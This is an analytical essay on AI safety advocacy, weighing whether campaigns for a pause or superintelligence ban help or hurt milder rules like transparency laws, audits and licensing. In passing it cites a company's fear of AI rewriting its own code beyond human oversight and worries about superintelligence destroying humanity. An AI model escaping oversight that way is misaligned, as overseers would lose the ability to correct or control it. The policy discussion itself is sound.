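# Is an AI Pause an Ally or an Opponent of Milder AI Regulation?

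## The proposals, their backers and the question

People who want governments to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much to ask for. Some want transparency rules, which would let companies keep building more capable systems but require them to publish safety plans and report accidents. Others want a pause, which would halt the development of AI systems more capable than today's for a time or until developers meet certain conditions. Both camps approach the same legislators, often with the same warnings, and each has reason to wonder whether the other is helping or hurting its chances.

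An advocate who gets one meeting with a lawmaker and can make only one request has to choose between a pause and a milder measure such as a transparency law. The transparency law may be too weak to matter if the risks are as large as the advocate believes. Asking for a pause might end the conversation, or it might make a transparency law look modest when somebody else asks for one a week later. If the lawmaker does vote for transparency, that vote could lead to stronger measures or become a reason to consider the matter closed.

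### The proposals in order of stringency

Stringency means how much a proposal would restrict AI developers compared with having no rule. From the least stringent to the most, the main proposals are these:

1. Voluntary commitments, which no law enforces. Six AI companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight in an accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.
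2. Transparency and incident reporting. California's Senate Bill 53 makes AI companies disclose their safety protocols and sets up a channel for reporting critical incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* welcomed it in 2025 as the first American law of its kind.
3. Mandatory audits, in which a third-party evaluator, an outside body, checks a developer's models or safety practices. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, would require them, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported.
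4. Licensing, in which a developer needs a regulator's approval. David Manheim suggested an agency on the model of the US Food and Drug Administration in 2023. According to *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, it would wave small systems through and examine the most advanced ones for signs of danger.
5. A conditional pause, a halt that takes effect only if a stated trigger occurs. Otto (2025), in *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, presented a treaty that would stop AI development once AI safety institutes judge its risks unacceptable.
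6. A pause. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposed a global treaty against training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 until developers know how to build them safely and under democratic control.
7. A superintelligence ban, a legal prohibition on building AI that exceeds human abilities, either for good or until scientists can show that it is safe. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, asks for one.

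Milder regulation means the binding rules in the middle of the list. These rules let frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, continue that work under duties such as published safety plans, incident reports, audits or testing.

The order is rough, since a licensing agency that refuses every application has in effect imposed a pause. Matthew Barnett, whose views *Pause For Thought* also reports, gave the example of nuclear power, where he thought strict regulators had nearly ended the construction of new plants for decades. A conditional pause restricts nobody until its trigger occurs. A superintelligence ban could leave companies freer than a pause would, at least for a while, because they could keep improving their models up to the banned level.

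Where that line falls depends on each proposal's wording. The Statement's definition covers AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, according to its press release (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in Congress, would also cover systems that only match humans across a broad range of tasks, according to its sponsors' summary (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

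### What people have meant by a pause

The word "pause" entered wide public debate in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the labs would not do so quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. The labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols.

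The request was narrow. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not affect most AI research or products already on the market, only the few companies able to train such models. From the start, the best-known call for a pause was also partly a call for milder regulation. The letter listed six other governance measures, and the institute hoped that the pause would "help channel the political will to address them."

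More than 30,000 people had signed the pause letter by that September, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people for *Why They're Worried* (2023), a paper for an MIT course. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. Many wanted the attention of regulators, developers or the public, and thought a dramatic letter was the way to get it.

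When Struckman and Kupiec asked what should happen next, the answers covered almost the full range of proposals listed above. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, wanted someone to be able to scrutinize the data and training methods behind new models, but did not want OpenAI to stop its work. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, asked for transparency, oversight committees and less public access to the largest models. Phillip Isola of MIT would have been more comfortable if development were limited to research settings, and he and Vardi both raised the idea of controls like those governments apply to nuclear and biological weapons. Koppel, another signatory, thought nobody could safely develop anything beyond GPT-4.

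The sample is small and includes only signatories who chose to reply, as Struckman and Kupiec admit. It still shows that a signature on a pause letter is poor evidence that the signer wants a pause, because some signatories were using the letter to press for milder regulation.

Specialists did not agree on the term either. Later in 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI among people who nearly all thought the technology dangerous. By the account in *Pause For Thought*, the organizers could find nobody to defend the six-month version. Critics thought it would end before the companies were ready to train their next big models anyway, and that it would cost the more careful companies their lead. What people did defend fell into three groups:

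- a "surgical" pause, which starts just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts about as long as the leading developers can afford without losing their lead;
- a "regulatory" pause, which lasts until a capable regulator is in place;
- a total stop.

Manheim was surprised by how misleading the terms were. He wrote that many opponents "were opposed to something different than what supporters were interested in ..."

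A single company could carry out a surgical pause alone. That would be a partial pause, meaning one that leaves out some countries, companies or kinds of AI progress. By contrast, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed that states limit computing power, lower the limits as algorithms improved, and ban human-level AI outright. In its 2024 text, PauseAI drew the line at GPT-4, which developers have long since passed. A government that applied the text literally would now stop companies from training even replacements for models that people already use.

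The Statement on Superintelligence, released on October 22, 2025, sets no thresholds. Its one sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that development will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the time the Future of Life Institute published that month's newsletter, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, considered this the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, and its *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the proposal a "moratorium." But Hardin quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, telling the Future of Life Institute that it was "not a ban or even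 a moratorium in the usual sense," only a requirement for adequate safety measures. People can read the same sentence as the most radical demand in the debate or as a strict form of product safety law. That ambiguity probably helped to gather signatures, but it also makes it hard to say what a lawmaker who endorses the Statement has agreed to.

### Who backs what at the end of 2026

PauseAI has organized supporters in more than 15 countries and has run on about $600,000 since 2023. It publicly demands a pause on advanced general-purpose AI that ends in a binding treaty. PauseAI US is a separate body with its own leadership and approach. But da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal." They argue that a movement needs one clear demand and cannot rally behind a hedged portfolio of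 policies. PauseAI leaves most policy drafting to other groups, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the dangers of superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) present such a draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It combines limits on training with the tracking of AI chips and legal bans on dangerous research, and they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

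The moderate policy groups want binding rules without a pause. The best single record of their position is a letter to the leaders of the US Senate that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published on September 16. The other signatories include Encode AI, the Secure AI Project and the Center for AI Safety's political arm. The groups ask for mandatory safety standards set by the government rather than the companies, and for compulsory independent audits. They also ask Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. They call these demands a minimum and do not ask for a pause.

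The Future of Life Institute, which wrote both the 2023 pause letter and the superintelligence statement, signed the same letter. Malo Bourgon of MIRI also signed it, as an individual. So at least some people who want a ban will also endorse milder rules and do not treat the two as rivals. It is harder to tell whether moderate groups support a pause, since a group that privately favors one has little reason to say so.

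Frontier developers have mostly kept away from calls to stop. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not sign the 2023 letter, as Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted, although some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the 2025 Statement. The companies have most readily accepted the mildest option. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the White House accord of September as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does include independent audits, and Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but companies joined voluntarily. By December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described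 the industry as increasingly open to regulation, though this general openness does not commit any company to a particular bill.

Some opponents of a pause oppose any regulation of AI. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* recounts that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in 2023 condemning even "risk management" and "trust and safety". For somebody with that view, an audit law and a pause differ only in degree. Others object to a pause for different reasons. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose opposed one partly on safety grounds, arguing that it would push development towards less careful labs and countries. Barnett, who also had strong doubts about a pause, was willing to consider licensing. Someone who tells a lawmaker they oppose a pause may hold any of these positions.

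### Two questions in one

The question of whether a pause is an ally or an opponent of milder regulation has two parts. The first is whether campaigning for a pause makes audits and transparency laws easier or harder to pass. The second is whether passing milder rules makes a pause more or less likely. Both concern cross-effects, which are changes in one proposal's chances that result from campaigning for, or passing, another.

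The answers can differ because campaigning and passing a law work in different ways. Campaigning influences lawmakers, companies and voters through a demand that may never become law. Passing a law changes what inspectors can find out and what companies are used to, and it may also change how worried the public remains once a government has acted. Evidence about one cross-effect is therefore of little use in judging the other. Six months after its pause letter, the Future of Life Institute could point to a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. These events are evidence only about campaigning, and weak evidence, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 had both appeared shortly before the letter and might have prompted much of this activity anyway.

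All four combinations of answers are possible, as a single example, an audit law, can show.

| | Passing milder rules brings a pause nearer | Passing milder rules puts a pause off |
|---|---|---|
| **Calling for a pause helps milder rules** | Alarm over AI wins an audit law, and the auditors' findings then strengthen the case for a halt. | Alarm over AI wins an audit law, and the law then calms the worry that drove the pause campaign. |
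| **Calling for a pause harms milder rules** | Lawmakers who fear a pause reject the audit law too, although it would have led towards a pause. | Lawmakers who fear a pause reject the audit law; where one does pass, it takes the place of a pause. |

da Rui and Fournes belong in the top left. They hold that an organized constituency for a pause is "net positive for any serious safety policy, not just a pause," and that each country's adoption of rules makes it costlier for others to hold out. They were also appealing for funds when they wrote this, so it is best taken as a statement of their strategy.

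The mixed cases are awkward for the advocate in the lawmaker's office. In the top right, someone who wants audits should welcome the pause campaigners, but the campaigners have reason to fear that they will help pass audits that make a pause less likely. In the bottom left, someone who wants a pause would do best to ask for audits and not mention the pause. The answer may also depend on the version of each proposal. A conditional pause might frighten fewer lawmakers than a total stop, and an audit law with real powers might lead to stronger measures when a weak disclosure rule would not. Either cross-effect could also be close to zero, in which case the advocate can ask for whatever seems most worth having, given the odds of getting it.

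## The case that calling for a pause helps milder regulation

Holly Elmore came to AI safety from animal advocacy, and in 2023 she based her case for public campaigning on what she had seen there. The Humane League, an animal welfare group, asks meat producers to treat animals somewhat better and protests when they refuse. More radical activists, such as Direct Action Everywhere, might break into a farm at night and film the conditions. A company aware of that alternative has more reason to sign a modest pledge. Elmore distinguishes an "inside game," working within the system one wants to change, from an "outside game," pressing on it from outside. She thinks each works better alongside the other.

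Elmore argued that the AI safety movement did almost no public campaigning, since its people took jobs at AI companies or advised officials quietly. She began organizing PauseAI US to fill that gap, and chose a pause as her demand because it is short and hard to misread, whereas "regulate AI" can mean almost anything. In her view, campaigners' job is to show that voters want what the law is for, so that lawmakers can stand up to the industry's lobbyists. Campaigners do not need to draft the law themselves.

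Elmore wants a global, indefinite pause for its own sake, but she also expects the campaign for it to make licensing, monitoring and other rules easier to pass. This could happen in several ways, which depend on different facts about lawmakers.

### Widening the Overton window

The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without seeming extreme. Joseph Overton worked at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. According to the center's *What is the Overton Window* (2025), he devised the idea in the mid-1990s to show potential donors how an organization that fights no elections and casts no votes could still influence policy. He lined up the policies on an issue by how much they involve the government. For schools, the line runs from no public role to compulsory federal schooling. The window covers a group of neighboring policies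 on this line, and it can shift, widen or shrink.

The Mackinac Center uses drunk driving as its example. Americans were fairly lenient about it in 1980, when Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving after a drunk driver killed her daughter. Decades of campaigning later, all 50 states have tough penalties, and a politician who proposed weakening them would be very unpopular.

AI policies can be ordered by stringency, with a pause or a ban near one end. If campaigners make a pause acceptable to discuss, the Overton window stretches towards it, and a licensing bill that was once at the edge of the window is now well inside. PauseAI works on this theory. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an attendee's account of a gathering of pause advocates, lists shifting the window as part of the group's strategy.

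The views of Overton and his colleague Lehman support only part of this argument. As Rebecca Brown of Oxford explains, Overton saw little point in advocating policies that the public finds unacceptable, since almost no politician will back them, and thought advocates should try to change the debate instead. Lehman (2009) wrote that "policy change follows political change, which itself follows social change," and that politicians who move the window themselves are rare. These views support a public campaign for a pause, but they give no reason to ask lawmakers for one before the public accepts the idea. Pause campaigners would also have to persuade people, as Lightner's group had to, because making a radical demand does not move the window by itself.

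So the mechanism needs a campaign that changes public opinion and lawmakers who follow opinion closely enough to notice. Elmore thinks the change is already well under way and that her colleagues have forgotten how fast it came. In *Overton window shift amnesia* (June 2026), she argues that people forget such shifts because they remember themselves as a little ahead of their time and apply that memory to today's standards. They come to believe they always held views that were once radical. Her main comparison is gay marriage, which she remembers almost no older person around her supporting in 2000.

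AI safety experts in Berkeley, she recalls, told her in 2023 that a pause was all but impossible. She gives four signs of how far things have moved since then:

- Americans now rank the danger from AI as a more important issue than abortion or guns.
- Mitt Romney, the former senator and presidential candidate, called extinction risk from AI "our highest and most urgent national priority."
- The White House used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable model, which Elmore counts as a partial pause.
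- David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who had wanted to "let the private sector cook," shared an article saying that AI development should stop at once if its makers' direst warnings are true. He added the word "Yes."

These are striking changes in three years, but not all of them support Elmore's argument as strongly as Elmore suggests. Romney has left the Senate and no longer has to worry about voters, so his words are weak evidence of what a sitting senator can safely say. The White House order restricted the use of a model but did not stop Anthropic from developing the next one. Sacks endorsed a conditional statement, which someone who thinks the warnings are nonsense could also accept. Public opinion is also less clear than the first item suggests. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a Seismic Foundation survey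 of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Elmore was writing about Americans and about a broader worry, so both findings could be right.

It is even harder to say who moved the window. AI became far more capable over the same three years, and that alone might have alarmed politicians. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, accepts that this played a part but thinks the people who spoke bluntly to Congress deserve much of the credit. He says he found congressional staff receptive as early as the summer of 2023. This is only his impression of private meetings, but it suggests that some of the interest came before the most dramatic advances.

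### Looking moderate beside a ban

A second mechanism could work even if nobody changes their mind about AI, because people often judge a proposal by comparing it with the alternatives. If a committee must choose between voluntary commitments and a licensing bill, the bill is the extreme option. Once somebody proposes a ban, the bill becomes the middle option, and a lawmaker can vote for it while telling the industry that they helped prevent a ban. Sociologists call the influence of a movement's radical wing on its moderates the radical flank effect. It can help or hurt the moderates, and researchers have tried to measure it in experiments.

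Elmore also argues that calling for a pause changes the baseline against which people judge regulation. When people assume that more powerful AI is coming anyway, every restriction feels like a loss. A pause campaign asks them to start from a world where nobody builds such systems, so each system a regulator allows is a gain. The campaign also shifts the burden of proof to developers. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, Elmore said she wanted to escape "this bizarre situation where we have to prove that AI is dangerous." Licensing shifts the burden in the same way, so a lawmaker who accepts only part of the argument for a pause may well end up supporting licensing.

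Calls for a pause have already made a milder policy look moderate by contrast, but that policy was voluntary, which should worry supporters of binding rules. *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, 2023) complained about responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to add safeguards as its models become more dangerous. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that promoted the idea, had called it a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had used the same idea to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. Companies as well as campaigners can benefit from the contrast by presenting the policy they prefer as the middle ground.

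Calling for a pause makes an audit law or a licensing bill look moderate only if lawmakers see the pause as a real proposal and the bill as a separate one with different backers. A senator who sees AI safety as one movement with one agenda will view the audit law as a first step toward a pause rather than a moderate alternative.

### Conceding something to avoid something worse

The animal welfare example depends more on bargaining than on appearances. A meat company signs a pledge because it expects to be worse off if it doesn't. Elmore predicted that, under enough outside pressure, AI companies might beg independent evaluators to inspect them, if only to relieve the pressure from the public and the government. Without that pressure, the companies have little reason to agree to anything.

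Lawmakers can come under the same pressure from voters. PauseAI describes a member of the European Parliament who told its organizers that she agreed with them but could not act without public support. Even a lawmaker who disagrees with the campaigners might vote for an audit law to have something to show constituents who write in about AI.

For calls for a pause to help pass a milder law, lawmakers must believe that doing nothing will cost them votes, or that a harsher law will pass if they refuse a mild one. They must also expect the mild law to reduce the pressure on them. Committed pause campaigners probably won't stop because Congress has required audits, so the concession makes sense only if it satisfies the larger number of voters who are worried but aren't activists. This is awkward for anyone who wants a pause, because the pressure is most likely to produce an audit law when that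 law would weaken public demand for anything stricter.

The campaigns are still small by political standards. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, about 300 people came to the largest AI safety protest so far, while a petition against a proposed data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The petitioners had an easier task because their target was nearby and they needed only a local decision. Even so, a member of Congress who compares the two groups will see that the data center's opponents are the ones who could unseat them.

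Some organizers say their protests have already influenced AI companies. While recruiting for a July 11, 2026 march on the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they pointed to two statements made after an earlier protest. Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers verifiably did so, and OpenAI wrote that coordination, including slowing development, would become more important. The organizers' evidence is mostly that the statements came after the protest. They say they have further reasons to believe they influenced OpenAI but must keep them private for now, so nobody else can check them. They also mention a hunger strike aimed at Google DeepMind. Months later, the journalist Emily Chang asked DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, the strikers' own question, whether he would pause if everyone else did, and he answered. This is the easiest of the three cases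 to trace to a protest, though Chang might have thought of the question herself.

Anthropic's statement also has another explanation. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* connects the company's June proposal for enforcing and monitoring a slowdown with its fear of AI that rewrites its own code beyond human oversight. In April the company had already delayed the general release of its Mythos model because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. Both explanations could be partly true, since protesters may speed up a statement that a worried company would have made anyway. But even if the organizers are right about all three companies, they have shown only that protests can change what executives say about a pause, because no company in these examples gave way on an audit law or a licensing bill.

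### Saying how serious the danger is

The argument from candor is that people who privately want AI development to stop should say so publicly. Suppose an advocate believes that AI may well kill everyone and that development should stop, but asks only for reporting rules because these seem feasible. Leahy and Alfour call this lying, even if every word the advocate says is true, because it predictably leads the listener to believe something false. It also hurts those who do ask for a stop. Leahy and Alfour had often heard that theirs was a minority view and that most of the AI safety community disagreed with stopping right away. They tell anyone who feels constrained by what is sayable that "YOU ARE the Overton window." If prominent organizations, safety staff and company heads all said publicly what they told others in private, a stop would no longer sound extreme. *Safety researchers should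 take a public stance* (2025) makes the same request of people inside AI companies who would prefer a ban.

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) applies the argument to a milder bill, California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares describes the bill as more or less requiring annual safety reports from AI companies. He had advised the people drafting it to say openly that AI could cause human extinction. After the veto, a friend who had helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have become law. Soares instead noticed that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary young industry, or as a gift to its biggest companies. He thought this was natural, because people who really expected everyone to die would not ask for annual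 paperwork, so the request seemed "fishy." He concedes that the veto fits his friend's view as well as his own.

Soares also cites a dinner with an elected official, where he urged the guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim anyone made was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied, "My worries are much bigger than that," and described superintelligence wiping out humanity, starting perhaps within three years. Soares also reports how national security professionals responded to a blunt book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of about seven they approached, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement.

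Elected officials matter most to the fate of a bill, though, and most of them declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but when Soares wrote, none of them would endorse it publicly. Overton's model predicts this of politicians who are persuaded before their voters are. Candor seems able to win over some lawmakers, but it had not yet led them to take a public risk.

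Others reject the charge of dishonesty. One reply to Leahy and Alfour compares the moderates to someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it can pass. That person deceives nobody unless they deny wanting $20. Another reply argues that many of the accused think policies short of a pause could bring the risk below 10%. If so, they are not hiding a demand for a pause when they ask for milder rules.

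Soares also leaves more room for compromise than his title suggests. He thinks advocates can politely tell a senator what they believe and then offer to work together where their interests overlap. On that reading, an advocate can be frank about the danger and still ask only for an audit law. He doesn't promise that candor will help such a law pass. He recalls telling the drafters of SB 1047 that a franker bill would be less likely to become law, but would do more good to the debate and matter more if it did pass. Candor would help milder rules directly only if lawmakers judged how serious a danger is partly by the size of the request, and trusted an alarming witness more than a cautious one.

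### Making the next halt easier

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, has argued against colleagues who want a pause at some point but not yet. They assume that political will is fixed and would sustain a pause of perhaps a few months, so it would be foolish to use it early. They also fear that if governments stop AI and no danger appears, the public will be irritated and turn against AI safety altogether.

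Grace (2026) argued that a first pause would make a second much more likely. In her view, a major obstacle now is the feeling that a pause is impossible, and pausing once would remove that feeling and leave the mechanisms for pausing in place. She also thought it unwise to try something so important for the first time when everything depends on it. She thinks people already dislike AI a great deal but feel powerless because they have accepted that technological progress cannot be stopped. If they saw their institutions steer it, they would become more active. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, adds that waiting makes a pause harder to achieve, since companies will lobby more to keep going as AI earns more. He admits that job losses could have the opposite effect by making the public angrier.

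Grace's argument is about a pause that actually happens, so only some of it applies to a campaign for one. But the same fatalism can weaken support for milder rules, because a voter who thinks nobody can control AI has no more reason to support audits than to support a pause. A government that had learned to track chips and inspect training runs for a pause could also use those skills to enforce an audit law.

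Readers replying to Grace raised the pandemic as a counterexample. Governments learned a good deal from imposing lockdowns in 2020, but they also created an organized opposition that would resist future ones. Another reader answered that lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, while a halt to AI research would barely affect most people. This is probably true of a pause that leaves existing products alone. Lawmakers would still have to remember the first pause as bearable and worthwhile, and if it ended with no visible danger averted, opponents could easily argue that it had been unnecessary.

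## The case that calling for a pause harms milder regulation

Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, argued in 2024 that the image of the Overton window misleads the people who rely on it, because it makes it easy to forget that political demands can backfire. Someone who tries to push a real window open either opens it further or fails to move it. But if lawmakers find a proposal absurd, they may take its advocates less seriously, along with everything else those advocates ask for. Levin granted that the theory of the Overton window allows for such a backfire.

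Levin's argument depends on how little time policymakers have. An aide who covers several subjects cannot work through the technical case for an audit law, so the aide considers whether its advocates seem credible and whether other experts agree with them. If the advocates have also called for a halt to AI development and the aide finds that ridiculous, the aide will take the audit law less seriously too. Levin thought effective people in Washington more often look for small wins than start from their ideal policy and make concessions.

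This hurts an audit law only if policymakers judge by such signals, see support for a pause as discrediting, and hold it against people who are now asking only for audits. Levin said he knew of little systematic evidence either way and asked for some. Most people who replied offered their own experience instead.

### What policymakers complain about

Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, asked 20 to 40 policymakers outside AI safety circles what annoyed them about meetings. None complained that ideas were too radical. The closest complaint was about people who don't understand why something can't happen, for instance because a particular committee has to approve it, and who then get upset about the delay. Many policymakers were curious about the more speculative dangers, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. Wasil concluded that advocates discredit themselves by being uninformed, being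 rude or having nothing specific to ask for, rather than by holding radical beliefs.

His survey was informal, and it asked about meetings in general rather than about a pause. Officials who think a group is extreme may never agree to meet it, so they would have no annoying meeting to report. Officials can also enjoy hearing a radical idea without wanting to be publicly associated with it, which would match the private praise and public silence Soares encountered in Congress.

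Levin answered that being radical and being uninformed are different faults but tend to go together. The less familiar a proposal is, the better its advocates have to explain it, and radical proposals usually need more complicated procedures. For example, amending existing export control law is fairly simple, while a new agency to license training runs is far from what Washington would consider and hard to set up. Pause advocates are therefore more likely to make the errors that Wasil's policymakers disliked, although a group that learned the procedures could avoid them.

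Another respondent, who had long experience in Washington, doubted that legislators care much about credibility and consensus. Congress now passes fewer bills than in any modern period, and those it passes tend to be very large. Some transform an entire policy area, as Obamacare did. Others are packages that Congress has to pass, such as the renewal of the Federal Aviation Administration's powers, to which members attach many small proposals. The respondent took this to mean that conditions favor big requests. But the packages seem to favor small ones, since a short audit requirement could be added to one much more easily than a halt to AI development could. Levin pointed to the farm lobby, which quietly makes friends with everyone and collects tens of billions of dollars in subsidies each year. He expected both sides to keep finding examples that suited them.

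Gabriel Alfour, who devised a plan at the campaign group ControlAI to lobby lawmakers directly, thinks the concern with respectability is misplaced. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), he argues that most policymakers have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. An aide who has never heard of pause advocates won't think less of their allies for the association. But this becomes less true as AI becomes a campaign issue and more lawmakers learn about the pause and who supports it.

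### Warnings and demands

Wasil listed public statements that he thought had done a lot of good, including the 2023 pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and a sentence from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Levin agreed about Hinton and the sentence, but said they differed from the letter because they described a danger without calling for drastic action. He was unsure whether the letter had helped or hurt.

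Levin objected most to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*, which called for a worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Levin regularly heard people mention "bombing datacenters" as an example of an extreme policy. Sometimes the comparison seemed to make a milder idea look reasonable, but at other times people used it to argue that "doomers" want crazy things and should be ignored. Often they took it as a sign that doomers don't understand politics.

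Levin kept no count, and few pause campaigners talk about airstrikes. Still, his account suggests that one radical statement can both help and hurt milder proposals, depending on who repeats it and why. Opponents of regulation will repeat whichever sentence does the most damage. Wasil pointed out that they also have every reason to call any rule radical, whatever pause advocates say. The fight over California's SB 1047 supports his point. The bill contained no pause, yet at least one person on the losing side recalls a great deal of lying about it. But when advocates publicly demand a pause, opponents can quote them accurately.

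If Levin is right to separate warnings from demands, advocates who speak frankly but ask only for audits avoid most of the harm he describes. A warning also stays useful longer than a demand. One signatory of the pause letter later called it somewhat premature, for fear of crying wolf. Another person replied that the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning had not cried wolf and was probably more useful by then than when it appeared.

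### Condemning a pause to look balanced

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie, shifted the argument from credibility to political positioning in *Press Play To Continue* (2026). He published it in March, days after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data center construction. A moderate lawmaker with an AI proposal has to satisfy worried voters without alarming powerful donors. Leicht thinks the easiest way to show that the proposal is not against growth or technology is to condemn the moratorium.

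Leicht presents this as a failure for pause advocates, and it may be, but it is less clearly a failure for milder rules. The lawmaker he imagines defends a proposal by condemning a pause, which is how a pause is supposed to make an audit bill look moderate. Milder rules suffer if lawmakers condemn the pause and then feel they have done enough, or if, after loudly arguing that restrictions help China, they cannot easily vote for any.

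Leicht also argues that a radical flank can help only if moderates share its broad goals but want gentler means. He sees no such moderates here, because moderate Democrats rejected the data-center bill's entire premise within hours. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia called a moratorium "idiocy" on the day of the announcement, according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026), and said it would only let China move quicker. Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania called it "China First." KIRO 7 reported that most lawmakers of both parties rejected the idea. Leicht adds that a recent proposal from Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan hardly seemed to be about the same issues.

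Fetterman's full statement, in Fox News' *Fetterman slams AI data center moratorium proposal China First*, supports Leicht's argument less than the slogan does. In the same post, Fetterman wrote that the country could "put appropriate guardrails in place" without handing China a win. He is a moderate who rejected a halt but endorsed something milder, although a promise of unspecified guardrails doesn't commit him to anything. Also, neither senator was responding to a proposal to stop training more capable models. The bill was about building data centers, and Axios had asked Warner about a moratorium as a way to ease the transition to AI.

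Whether moderates share the flank's goals depends on how one describes those goals. If the goal is to slow AI down, an audit law is not a milder version of a pause, and Leicht's description of Congress in March was fair. If the goal is to prevent a catastrophe, an audit law is a milder version of a pause, and the policy groups that wrote to Senate leaders in September are the moderates he could not find. Some have since appeared in Congress too. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reported that in November Senator Mark Kelly demanded safeguards and independent examiners inside AI companies, while Sanders demanded a pause. By September, Warner was arguing that the country could strengthen AI safety without losing to China, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety without losing race* (2026). Newsweek put Slotkin's remarks under a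 heading that described her as calling for a pause, though it quoted her only on setting limits.

Leicht has softened a little. In ChinaTalk's August interview *How AI becomes a political crisis*, he still opposed an indefinite pause but could imagine a good version of a coordinated slowdown. He also thought a campaign to slow AI down by restricting data centers would get "some moderates interested."

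Leicht also doubts that the radical flank would help, because of what moderates would borrow from it. A climate activist can welcome almost any law that cuts emissions, but Leicht thinks a diluted pause could make AI more dangerous. He also thinks moderates would take up popular fears about jobs and leave out catastrophic risk because it sounds strange. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a pause advocate's reply, argues that he wrongly assumes a campaign for an international pause creates support only for weaker pauses. According to the reply, the campaign could also make people aware of the danger and readier to support other policies against it. The reply adds that Leicht treats the political climate as fixed when concern about AI is growing faster than concern about any other issue.

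### Who gets the blame

In response, Leicht agreed that a movement against AI will arise whatever safety advocates do. He objects to their tying the risk of extinction to it, because he thinks they are strong enough to damage their own position but too weak to steer the movement. This narrows his claim considerably, because if somebody is going to demand a moratorium anyway, moderates will have something to condemn, and safety advocates control only whether they are condemned with it.

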